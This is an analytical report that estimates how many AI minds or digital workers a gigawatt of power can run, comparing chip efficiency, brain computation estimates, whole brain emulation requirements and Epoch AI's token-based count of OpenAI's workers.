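SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes Blackwell Ultra as an upgrade that mainly adds memory and 4-bit speed. Rubin's speed figures come from NVIDIA, and its power figure comes from Sharma. Ironwood is the seventh generation of Google's in-house AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives Ironwood's 8-bit speed as about 4.6 quadrillion operations a second, and XPU.pub reports that it needs about as much power as Blackwell.

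Google has also announced an eighth generation of TPUs, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists as coming soon. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Google's claim that the new chips double Ironwood's performance per watt, which would put them near 8 trillion FLOP per joule. But the new chips can calculate at 4 bits and Ironwood can't, so some or all of the doubling could come from using shorter numbers.

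### From the chip to the whole data center

Less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the AI chips themselves, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If the share is exactly half, each 1,200-watt Blackwell chip accounts for 2,400 watts of the data center's power. With a facility overhead factor of 1.25, cooling and power conversion take 480 of those watts, and the rest of the server, such as its ordinary processors and network equipment, takes 720.

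Epoch AI's utilization range of 5% to 30% lowers Blackwell's efficiency further, to the following values in trillions of FLOP per joule (own arithmetic).

| What the calculation includes | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip alone, 1,200 watts | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| The rest of the server, 1,920 watts | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Facility overhead, 2,400 watts | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Utilization of 30% | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
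| Utilization of 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

At 16 bits, Blackwell is already down to a trillion FLOP per joule before any loss from utilization. Sharma's sustained figure of a trillion is therefore optimistic for this chip, which reaches it only at 4 bits and near the top of Epoch AI's utilization range. Sharma describes a trillion as roughly a tenth of Blackwell's sparse 16-bit peak, but in the same paper that peak is 4 trillion. The dense peak is 2 trillion, which leaves only a factor of two to cover the server, the cooling and the time the chip is idle.

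The figure is easier to defend with Rubin chips. If half of the data center's power again goes to the chips, Rubin sustains 1.1 to 1.5 trillion FLOP per joule at 8 bits and 30% utilization, and 2.3 to 2.9 trillion at 4 bits (own arithmetic). NVIDIA's plans imply more FLOP per joule, because they fit 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 watts for each chip and everything around it. But NVIDIA doesn't say whether the 100 megawatts include cooling, and each chip draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, which leaves little of the 2,500 for other equipment.

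OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center in Texas will have a capacity of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and its builder plans for 1.2 gigawatts. That is about 1.7 trillion FLOP per joule before accounting for utilization, which is between the Blackwell table's 16-bit and 8-bit figures for the whole facility.

### Minds per gigawatt

A trillion FLOP per joule is a reasonable round number for new hardware doing low-precision work. At that rate, a gigawatt supplies 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table divides this by the low, middle and high values of Carlsmith's synapse count. The last two columns replace the trillion FLOP per joule with a poor case (Blackwell at 16 bits and 5% utilization) and a good case (Rubin at 4 bits and 30% utilization). Both are own calculations, assuming Rubin draws 2,050 watts.

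| FLOP/s per mind | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind | Minds per gigawatt, poor case | Minds per gigawatt, good case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 100 million | 10 | 5.2 million | 260 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 1,000 | 52,000 | 2.6 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 520 | 26,000 |

The choice of hardware, precision and utilization changes the number of minds by a factor of about 50, while the choice of brain estimate changes it by a factor of 10,000. A single Blackwell chip at 4 bits and 30% utilization performs 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It could run 300 minds at the lowest brain estimate or three at the middle one. At the highest estimate, one mind would need 33 chips, nearly half of the 72 in an Nvidia rack.

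### Whether a 4-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one

Moving Blackwell from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the number of minds, though the chip and its power supply stay the same. A stricter rule would weight each operation by its length, so that a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. Blackwell then gains nothing from lower precision, because it processes about 33 trillion bits per joule at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Rubin still gains, processing roughly the same amount as Blackwell at 16 bits and about twice as much at 8 or 4 (own arithmetic).

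That rule is too strict for language models, which only need enough precision to keep giving good answers. Short numbers can be good enough for that if the format is well designed. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, so the same 16 possible values can stand for tiny numbers in one part of the model and large ones in another.

The numerical precision needed to simulate a brain depends on what the machine has to calculate. At Carlsmith's low figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s, it only adds a fixed weight to a neuron's voltage each time a spike arrives. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses an estimate that a synapse stores 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. A 4-bit weight, with 16 values, would lose some of that detail, but not much.

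The high end of the range, 10¹⁷, allows for models that track how synapses or neurons change over time. Each time-step changes a value only slightly, and a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so most of these changes would round to zero. So a 4-bit operation can reasonably count in full at the low end of the range, but not at the high end.

Matching precision to the task this way widens the range of estimates. At 30% utilization, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips runs 125 million minds if each needs 10¹³ FLOP/s at 4 bits, and about 3,100 if each needs 10¹⁷ at 16 bits. The high count is 40,000 times the low one, compared with 10,000 times when both use the same precision (own arithmetic).

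### The efficiency trend and the count in 2030

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years implies growth of about 29% a year. The same overview lists the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, as having about three times the efficiency of the A100, released four years earlier. That is growth of about 32% a year, which favors the slower rate (own arithmetic).

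Starting from a million minds per gigawatt in late 2026, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, four years of growth would give these counts for late 2030 (own arithmetic):

- At 40% a year: 1.4⁴ = 3.8, so 3.8 million minds per gigawatt at 260 watts each
- At 29% a year: 1.29⁴ = 2.8, so 2.8 million minds per gigawatt at about 360 watts each

The same multipliers give 280 to 380 million minds at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and 28,000 to 38,000 at 10¹⁷.

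Even the slower rate may be hard to keep up. Part of the past gain came from using fewer bits for each number, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce them further. Rubin can store a model's weights as 3-bit codes, each of which picks one of eight values from a table. This saves memory and the energy used to move data, but the chip still multiplies at 8 bits.

At 16 bits, efficiency barely changed from Blackwell to Rubin. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin at about 1.6 times Blackwell's speed, and its power draw is 1.5 to 1.9 times as high. At 8 and 4 bits, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast, so its efficiency roughly doubles. Sharma finds no clear gain in FLOP per joule even at 4 bits, but the paper's 8-bit and 4-bit figures for Blackwell are about double NVIDIA's, apparently because they divide the speed of a two-chip module by the power of one chip.

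Rubin's improvement over Blackwell is larger in actual data center work, largely because its memory is faster. To write a token, a language model's chips fetch the model's weights from memory and do only a little arithmetic with each one. Operators therefore batch many users' requests so that one fetch serves them all. Smaller batches give each user faster answers but leave the arithmetic circuits idle until data arrives. According to NVIDIA's specifications, Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes a second, compared with 8 trillion for Blackwell, and its links to other chips carry 3 trillion bytes a second, compared with 1.8 trillion.

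Ibarra and colleagues compared Nvidia's Rubin and Blackwell Ultra chips by tokens per second per megawatt. When each user receives up to 100 tokens a second, Rubin produces about twice as many as Blackwell Ultra. Near 200 tokens a second, where batches are smaller, it produces about four times as many. Rubin's peak 4-bit efficiency is only 1.4 to 1.8 times as high, so its utilization at the faster speed must be two to three times better (own arithmetic). The Rubin results are early and come from the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran an older model, DeepSeek R1, on a pre-production rack. Nvidia's charts show a tenfold gain, but they compare Rubin with Blackwell results from 2025, and Blackwell's software has improved a lot since.

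Better memory and networking could therefore raise the number of minds even if peak FLOP per joule stops improving. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a workload that already reaches 30% could improve by a factor of 3.3 at most this way.

### Whether the brain is more efficient than a chip

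Sharma writes that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times more efficient than current AI hardware. Olin-Ammentorp finds that some chips already approach or exceed the low end of his estimate for the brain. Both put the brain's power use at 20 watts, so that figure doesn't explain their disagreement.

Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second, which gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. He compares this with a survey of 170 AI chips. Most fall below 3.5 trillion, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close to or pass that figure. If current trends continue, he expects a digital multiplication to take no more energy than a synaptic operation within about a decade. At 4 bits, the peak efficiencies of Blackwell and Rubin are already within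 his range for the brain.

Sharma assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 50 to 5,000 trillion per joule, and compares this with the trillion per joule that a chip sustains. Those figures put the brain 1.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude ahead, slightly more than the advantage given in the paper's text. The table shows how many times more efficient the brain is for each pairing of a brain estimate with a way of rating a chip (own arithmetic).

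| Chip efficiency | Olin-Ammentorp's brain estimate | Sharma's brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's 4-bit peak, 8.3 trillion FLOP per joule | 0.4 to 4 | 6 to 600 |
| Sustained, 1 trillion FLOP per joule | 3.5 to 35 | 50 to 5,000 |

The brain's advantage becomes 14 to 140 times larger if we use Sharma's brain estimate instead of Olin-Ammentorp's, and about 8 times larger if we use the chip's sustained speed instead of its peak. Sustained speed is the fairer comparison because the brain figures describe average activity, including synapses that are idle at any moment.

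Scientists can measure the brain's power, but both papers assume the number of operations, so a claim about the brain's efficiency restates the watts-per-mind figure. If chips sustain a trillion FLOP per joule, they can perform 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts, and they match its efficiency if a mind needs that much computation. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain is 50 times more efficient, and if it needs 10¹³, the chips are twice as efficient. The brain is probably more efficient, since the break-even point lies near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how much computation a mind needs.

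Comparing energy per word avoids this problem. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compares this with public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips and finds that the models use clearly less energy per word. He assumes two tokens per word. At the more usual four tokens for every three words, the models would use even less.

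The comparison favors the models in other ways too. While a person talks, the brain also sees, keeps the body upright and runs its organs. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for all of this toward the words, reasoning that the brain can't switch it off. A spoken word may also follow a lot of silent thought. At the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI assumes for thinking, the brain would use only about 3 joules per word (own arithmetic).

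The models' low energy use also depends on batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as (mb + k) ÷ b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy of loading the model's weights, and m is the energy each further request adds. A large batch spreads k over many users, so the energy per token approaches m, while a model that serves one user uses m + k for every token.

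CoreWeave's results give an idea of how much energy small batches use. When Rubin sends each user 300 tokens a second, it produces about 96,000 tokens a second per megawatt, or 10 joules per token. That is about 14 joules per word, more than twice the brain's 6. Each user's session draws about 3,100 watts but produces words 67 times faster than a person speaks (own arithmetic).

Brains don't share their work in this way. Each one holds its own memories and handles a single stream of experience, with no loss of efficiency. Simulations of a million different people would each need their own set of synapses, whereas a million copies of one AI model can share a single set of weights. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain's synapses store 59 to 590 trillion bytes, about 200 to 2,000 times what one Rubin chip holds. Memory therefore limits Rubin almost as much as it limits the V100. At NVIDIA's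 2,500 watts per chip, a gigawatt could power enough chips to hold only about 200 to 2,000 separate sets of synapses (own arithmetic).

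## A gigawatt of emulated brains

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what this would require, and researchers still use their definitions. An emulation has to produce the brain's behavior through the same internal steps, down to some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the right outward behavior.

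*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s assumes an AI that only has to match people's abilities and can use any method that works. An emulation can't take shortcuts so easily. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, researchers would record the brain's parts, learn the rules by which each part responds to its neighbors, and simulate the parts on a computer, all without having to understand how the brain thinks. This avoids a great deal of scientific work but takes more computing power, because researchers who don't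 know what a part does can't safely leave it out.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

The roadmap has eleven levels, running from large functional modules down to quantum effects. For eight of them, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to run a human brain at its natural speed:

FLOP/s = parts × FLOP per part at each time-step × time-steps per second

The table converts their totals at a trillion FLOP per joule (own arithmetic).

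| Level | What the software tracks | FLOP/s | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels (electrophysiology) | 10²² | 0.1 | 10 billion |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 0.0001 | 10 trillion |
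| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 0.00001 | 100 trillion |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 10⁻²² | 10³¹ |

Two of these totals don't follow cleanly from their inputs. For the spiking network at level 4, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per connection at each step, and 1,000 steps a second. The product is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure, which cuts the count to 100 minds per gigawatt.

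At level 5, the model divides neurons into 10¹⁵ short segments called compartments. The roadmap's printed figure of 10²² FLOP per second is right if each compartment needs 1,000 FLOP per time step, at 10,000 steps a second. But the roadmap gives 1,000 FLOP as the computation needed per millisecond, which makes the total 10²¹ FLOP per second, so a gigawatt could run one whole mind. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the Hodgkin-Huxley model with the same number of compartments, apparently because it treats 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as 1,200 FLOP per second. Correcting this also gives about 10²¹ (own arithmetic). Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable", so a tenfold difference is within what they would expect.

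An emulated person would also need a simulated body and surroundings. The roadmap allows about 100 trillion FLOP/s for a body with muscles and several hundred trillion for surroundings that convince all the senses. Together they would draw around 500 watts, which is negligible compared with a megawatt but would increase the power needed for a level 3 mind by about half.

For a spiking network, memory is a tighter limit than computation. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each of the network's 10¹⁵ connections, or 8,000 terabytes per brain. Holding that much takes about 28,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which together draw 69 megawatts at 2,500 watts each. A gigawatt could therefore power enough memory for only about 14 spiking brains, however fast the chips calculate (own arithmetic). Level 5 needs little more memory, 10,000 terabytes, so computation is again the tighter limit at that level.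 Zanichelli and colleagues likewise identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains.

### Which level is enough

In an informal poll, the experts at the 2007 workshop mostly chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two others suspected that an emulation might need some elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first. John Fiala, who proposed the original list of levels, thought that capturing what makes one brain different from another would require at least level 4, and that a full account would probably need level 6 or deeper. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that hosted the workshop, centers its estimate on level 5.

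Even the experts' preferred range, levels 4 to 6, runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which means anything from a thousand minds per gigawatt to one mind per 10,000 gigawatts.

The disagreement is about whether the brain has a level below which the details stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so software can imitate an old computer by copying its logic, without modeling the currents in its wires. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so nobody can predict the flow without simulating all of it. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the computer, perhaps with a cut-off at the synapse, where a simple rule might replace the chemistry. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

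Some evidence suggests that fine detail in the brain matters. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that, in researchers' computer models, single human neurons could perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. If so, a level of detail that works for emulating a mouse might be too coarse for a person. But neither finding shows that a simpler model of the neuron would fail, since a model can reproduce a neuron's influence on its neighbors while leaving out most of its chemistry.

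Zanichelli and colleagues want to collect structural, molecular and activity data from the same individual worms, zebrafish and fruit flies to test which details an emulation needs. Without such tests, the first human emulations may have to include more detail than they need. Sandberg and Bostrom expect later emulations to need less detail, so the watts per mind would fall even if the hardware stayed the same.

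### Krauss's 10 terawatts

The level 6 estimate is the same as Krauss's figure for one mind, which he used to argue that thinking machines are a long way off. He compared it with 10 watts for the brain, a factor of 10¹². Closing that gap takes about 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years.

Sandberg objects first to the operation count behind the 10 terawatts, which he puts at 4 × 10²⁰ a second or more. By that count, a graphics card of the time had about a hundred-billionth of a brain's capacity. Such cards could already transcribe speech fairly well, and speech recognition, though a small part of what a brain does, is surely more than a hundred-billionth of it. He also disputes the pace of efficiency gains, citing Koomey's law, an observed trend in which the energy per operation halves every 1.57 years. At that rate, forty halvings would take 63 years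 (own arithmetic). Finally, he points out that few AI developers expect to keep today's computer designs.

Krauss has turned out to be closer on the pace. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips imply a doubling every 2.1 to 2.7 years, so 40 doublings would take 84 to 108 years. His argument still fails, because a machine can be worth building even if it uses more than the brain's 10 watts, as long as someone can afford to power it. At a trillion FLOP per joule, Krauss's 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s per mind takes 400 megawatts, so a gigawatt could run two and a half such minds (own arithmetic). Most of the drop from 10 terawatts comes from using a good chip instead of the average computer of 2015, when many computers in use were old. The Titan X was already about 600 times more efficient than that average.

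Sandberg warned that one can get any energy answer one wants by choosing the operation count, and this applies to his own work too. In 2009 he used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a brain, to be safe. In 2016 he also cited 10¹⁸ as the median of published estimates. On the same hardware, a brain would need one megawatt at the lowest of these figures and 10 terawatts at the highest.

He finds one limit that depends less on the choice of chip. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 20 million bit erasures a second for each synapse on the brain's 20 watts. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP a second for each synapse, and an ordinary computer erases many bits per FLOP. So even with perfect components, a conventional machine at that temperature could barely emulate a brain in this much detail on 20 watts.

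### Simulations that researchers have run

Supercomputers have now run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In the largest simulation, from September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*) ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The TOP500 supercomputer ranking lists LineShine's power as 42.2 megawatts. The simulation used 81% of the machine, or about 34 megawatts (own arithmetic). It took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so its slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

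In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Lu, Zeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. Each simulated second took 65 to 119 seconds of real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports 14,012 graphics chips for a model of this size. If each chip and its share of the server drew 500 watts, the machine drew about 7 megawatts.

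Both models use very simple neurons, with connection patterns drawn partly at random to fit brain scans. In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers ran a third simulation that covers far less of a brain in far more detail. It models a mouse's cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and represents each neuron as a tree of compartments. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), Japan's Fugaku supercomputer took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. In 2006, the largest network of comparable neurons had less than half as many synapses and took nearly 6,000 seconds to simulate the same duration.

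Dividing Fugaku's speed by its efficiency gives its power. GeekWire reports a speed of more than 400 quadrillion FLOP/s, and Tom's Hardware reports an efficiency of 14.8 to 16.8 billion FLOP per joule. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse run used 145,728 of the 158,976 nodes listed by the University of Electro-Communications (2025). These figures imply a power draw of about 25 megawatts.

The table shows each machine's power multiplied by its slowdown, so that the runs can be compared with a mind that thinks at human speed. The figure for the mouse cortex is also scaled up to a human brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (own arithmetic).

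| Run | Synapses | Slowdown | Power | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, simple neurons | 100 trillion | unknown | 34 MW | 29 ÷ slowdown | 34 million × slowdown |
| Fudan, simple neurons | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | about 7 MW | 1.2 to 2.2 | 460 to 830 million |
| Fugaku, detailed neurons | 26 billion (mouse) | 32 | about 25 MW | 0.00003 to 0.0003 | 3 to 31 trillion |

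The multiplication assumes that a larger machine would be just as efficient, which is optimistic. A gigawatt could run about 140 copies of the Fudan model at its actual speed, with each copy taking more than a minute to simulate one second of brain activity.

These models also probably shouldn't be called minds. The LineShine model can't learn, because Feng and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. The Fudan model has only about 100 inputs per neuron in the cerebellum and 1,000 in the cortex. The Allen Institute, which helped build the mouse model, presents it as a way to study diseases and seizures. No one has scanned a whole human brain synapse by synapse, so an emulation can't yet copy one.

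The mouse run is still a useful check on the roadmap. Fugaku performed an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 seconds to simulate one second, a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Scaling this by synapse count to a human brain gives 9 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, almost the same as the 10²¹ to 10²² from the roadmap's inputs for level 5 (own arithmetic). The power requirement is much higher than the roadmap's table suggests because Fugaku managed only about 0.3 billion FLOP per joule on this work, less than 1/3,000 of a trillion. The resulting range of 3 to 31 terawatts includes Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. His figure is a fair estimate of the power needed to copy a brain in biophysical detail on an existing supercomputer, but a poor estimate of what thinking requires.

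Models with simpler neurons need far less hardware. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes one such model, of a macaque's visual cortex, that ran on a single graphics card in a desktop computer. It had 24.2 billion synapses, nearly as many as the mouse model.

### Hardware built for neurons

Supercomputers are badly suited to simulating brains. LineShine sustained 24 quadrillion FLOP/s in the brain simulation, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. Most neurons are silent at any moment, and those that fire send small messages to thousands of scattered targets. Messages in the LineShine run averaged 357 bytes, but network links need several thousand bytes at a time to approach full speed. The processors also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory about the synapses each spike reaches. Lu and colleagues found that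 communication and memory access also limited speed more than calculation did on graphics chips.

Neuromorphic chips are designed to avoid this waste by imitating the brain's layout. They store synapses close to the circuits that use them and compute mostly when a spike arrives. Lu and colleagues list SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS, TrueNorth and Loihi as examples, all meant to run spiking networks at very low power. Simulating such a chip on an ordinary supercomputer is very slow. IBM's simulation of a TrueNorth system with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses ran 388 times slower than real time on its Blue Gene/Q.

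LineShine reaches about 73 times as many FLOP/s on Linpack, the dense arithmetic test that TOP500 uses, as it did in its brain simulation, and Fugaku about 50 times as many (own arithmetic). A chip that ran spiking networks as efficiently as these machines run Linpack could cut energy use by roughly the same factor, if the simulations drew as much power as the test. This fits Sandberg's estimate that special-purpose hardware saves one or two orders of magnitude.

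Hardware could become far more efficient, judging by the energy it uses per synaptic event, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. The Fudan run had 47.8 trillion synapses firing 7 to 30 times a second. With the 500-watt assumption, that works out at 1.4 millionths of a joule per event at the slowest rate and 0.6 millionths at the fastest (own arithmetic). Quadrupling the rate less than doubled the running time, so much of the energy goes to work that the machine does whether or not a spike arrives. In the brain, an event uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, around a hundred million times less, by an estimate that Sandberg takes from Karlheinz Meier.

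Chips that perform simpler operations have already reached the range between the two. Sandberg cites a 2015 analog machine-learning chip that performed a trillion operations per joule, about 40 times as many as the Titan X. If a neuromorphic machine could handle a whole synaptic event for the same energy as one of those operations, 10⁻¹² joules, a brain with 10¹⁵ events a second would draw 1,000 watts, and a gigawatt would run a million such brains (own arithmetic). This estimate is optimistic, because a synaptic event involves fetching the synapse's strength and carrying the spike across the machine as well as doing the arithmetic.

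Applying these savings to the roadmap table would count them twice, because its trillion FLOP per joule is already the efficiency of special-purpose chips. Those chips are built for the dense arithmetic of AI and would probably fall well short of that figure on a spiking network. Neuromorphic hardware might make the table's thousand minds per gigawatt achievable at level 4, if it can also store a separate set of synapses for each brain. Feng and colleagues' software can regenerate synapses from a random seed whenever a spike needs them, which cut memory use to 22% of the original in one test. This works only because those synapses were random. A particular person's synapses have to come from a scan, and the machine has to store all of them.

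## Counting AI workers by what they produce

One way to count AI workers is to divide the work that a company's chips do in a day by the work that one person does in a day. This doesn't require estimating how many FLOP/s a brain performs or deciding how much of the brain's detail matters. The hard part is finding a unit of work that suits both people and machines.

In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. They worked out how many tokens OpenAI's model GPT-5 processed in a day, then divided by the number that matches one person's working day.

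### How many tokens OpenAI's chips process

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of them, about 480,000, to run finished models. *AI Chip Users* (Epoch AI, 2026) converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on dense 8-bit operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second, so 480,000 running continuously at peak speed could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ a day. The estimate uses 10²⁵ FLOP a day, which implies about 12% utilization (own arithmetic).

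For each token, a language model performs two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter (a stored number it uses for that token). OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, but Epoch AI guesses that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which means 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing 10²⁵ by those figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which the post rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

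A second estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. Based on that growth, Epoch AI projects about 4 billion a day for September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly adds perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

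A count of chips and a count of messages roughly agree, which is reassuring. Epoch AI's other check uses the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models processed in a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day. This check is weaker because, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) says, Google's totals very likely include the text its models read as well as the text they write. Reading usually accounts for most of the tokens.

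### How many tokens make a working day

One of Epoch AI's two ways of estimating a person's daily tokens uses thinking speed, which gives 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Counting only words spoken or typed would give a lower figure, but people think far more than they say. If one GPT-5 token is worth one human token, 19 trillion tokens a day amount to about 80 million workers.

The second way uses tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour working day would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the energy budget could run 2.4 to 24 million workers.

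Combining the two gives the published median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per workday. That figure is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed method seems mainly to raise the upper end of the interval (own arithmetic).

### Workers per gigawatt

The post doesn't give a power figure. At the 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent of OpenAI's fleet, the count comes to 13 million workers per gigawatt. A more cautious assumption of 1,400 watts allows for older servers and more cooling:

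- Power: 480,000 × 1,400 watts = 0.67 gigawatts
- Minds per gigawatt: 7 million ÷ 0.67 = about 10 million
- Watts per mind: 0.67 billion ÷ 7 million = about 96

These figures are this report's own calculations. The uncertainty about power is much smaller than the uncertainty about workers. At 1,400 watts, Epoch AI's interval runs from 600,000 to 450 million workers per gigawatt.

The count also leaves out the 56% of OpenAI's computing power that went to training and experiments. Including all 1.1 million chips would cut the result to about 4.5 million workers per gigawatt. That figure is fairer for an AI company as a whole, while 10 million is better for a data center that only runs finished models.

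### The gap between this count and the brain method

Epoch AI estimates 7 million workers and describes this as about 500 times the brain method's 100,000, but it is only 70 times as many.

The comparison was probably left over from an earlier draft. The post's abstract still gives OpenAI "tens of millions" of digital workers, and 500 times 100,000 is 50 million.

Part of the factor of 70 comes from counting hours differently. A brain running nonstop works the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts a day, so the brain method's count triples from 116,000 (the figure before rounding) to about 350,000 workers. Dividing 7 million by 350,000 leaves a factor of 20 (own arithmetic).

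A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in eight hours, while a digital worker uses 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The remaining gap therefore amounts to a claim that GPT-5 does a day's work with a twentieth of the computation a brain would use.

That may be because 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too high an estimate for the brain. The two methods agree if a brain performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range and half of Byrnes's upper bound. It may also be because a working brain does many things that aren't part of the work.

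The choice of tasks probably matters more. The count includes only tasks that AI can already do, and those tend to take it few tokens. By the same method, a pocket calculator would equal thousands of clerks if arithmetic were the only work counted. As AI takes on tasks it finds harder, the tokens per workday could rise and the gap could shrink.

The two estimates may be consistent, since the low end of Epoch AI's interval is 400,000 workers, close to the brain method's 350,000.

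### Whether a token is worth a thought

The obvious objection is that a human thought and a model's token are different things. People think partly in images and hunches that never become words, and a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

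The paper acknowledges that it is unknown how many human tokens one GPT-5 token is worth. It therefore mixes two conversions, a one-to-one exchange and one based on METR's software tasks, so that the answer doesn't depend too heavily on either. The resulting interval is wide enough to reflect the uncertainty, but mixing the conversions doesn't establish the actual exchange rate. The METR conversion is the better of the two because it at least compares a model and a person on the same task. It implies that GPT-5 uses 3 to 33 tokens for each token of human thought (own arithmetic).

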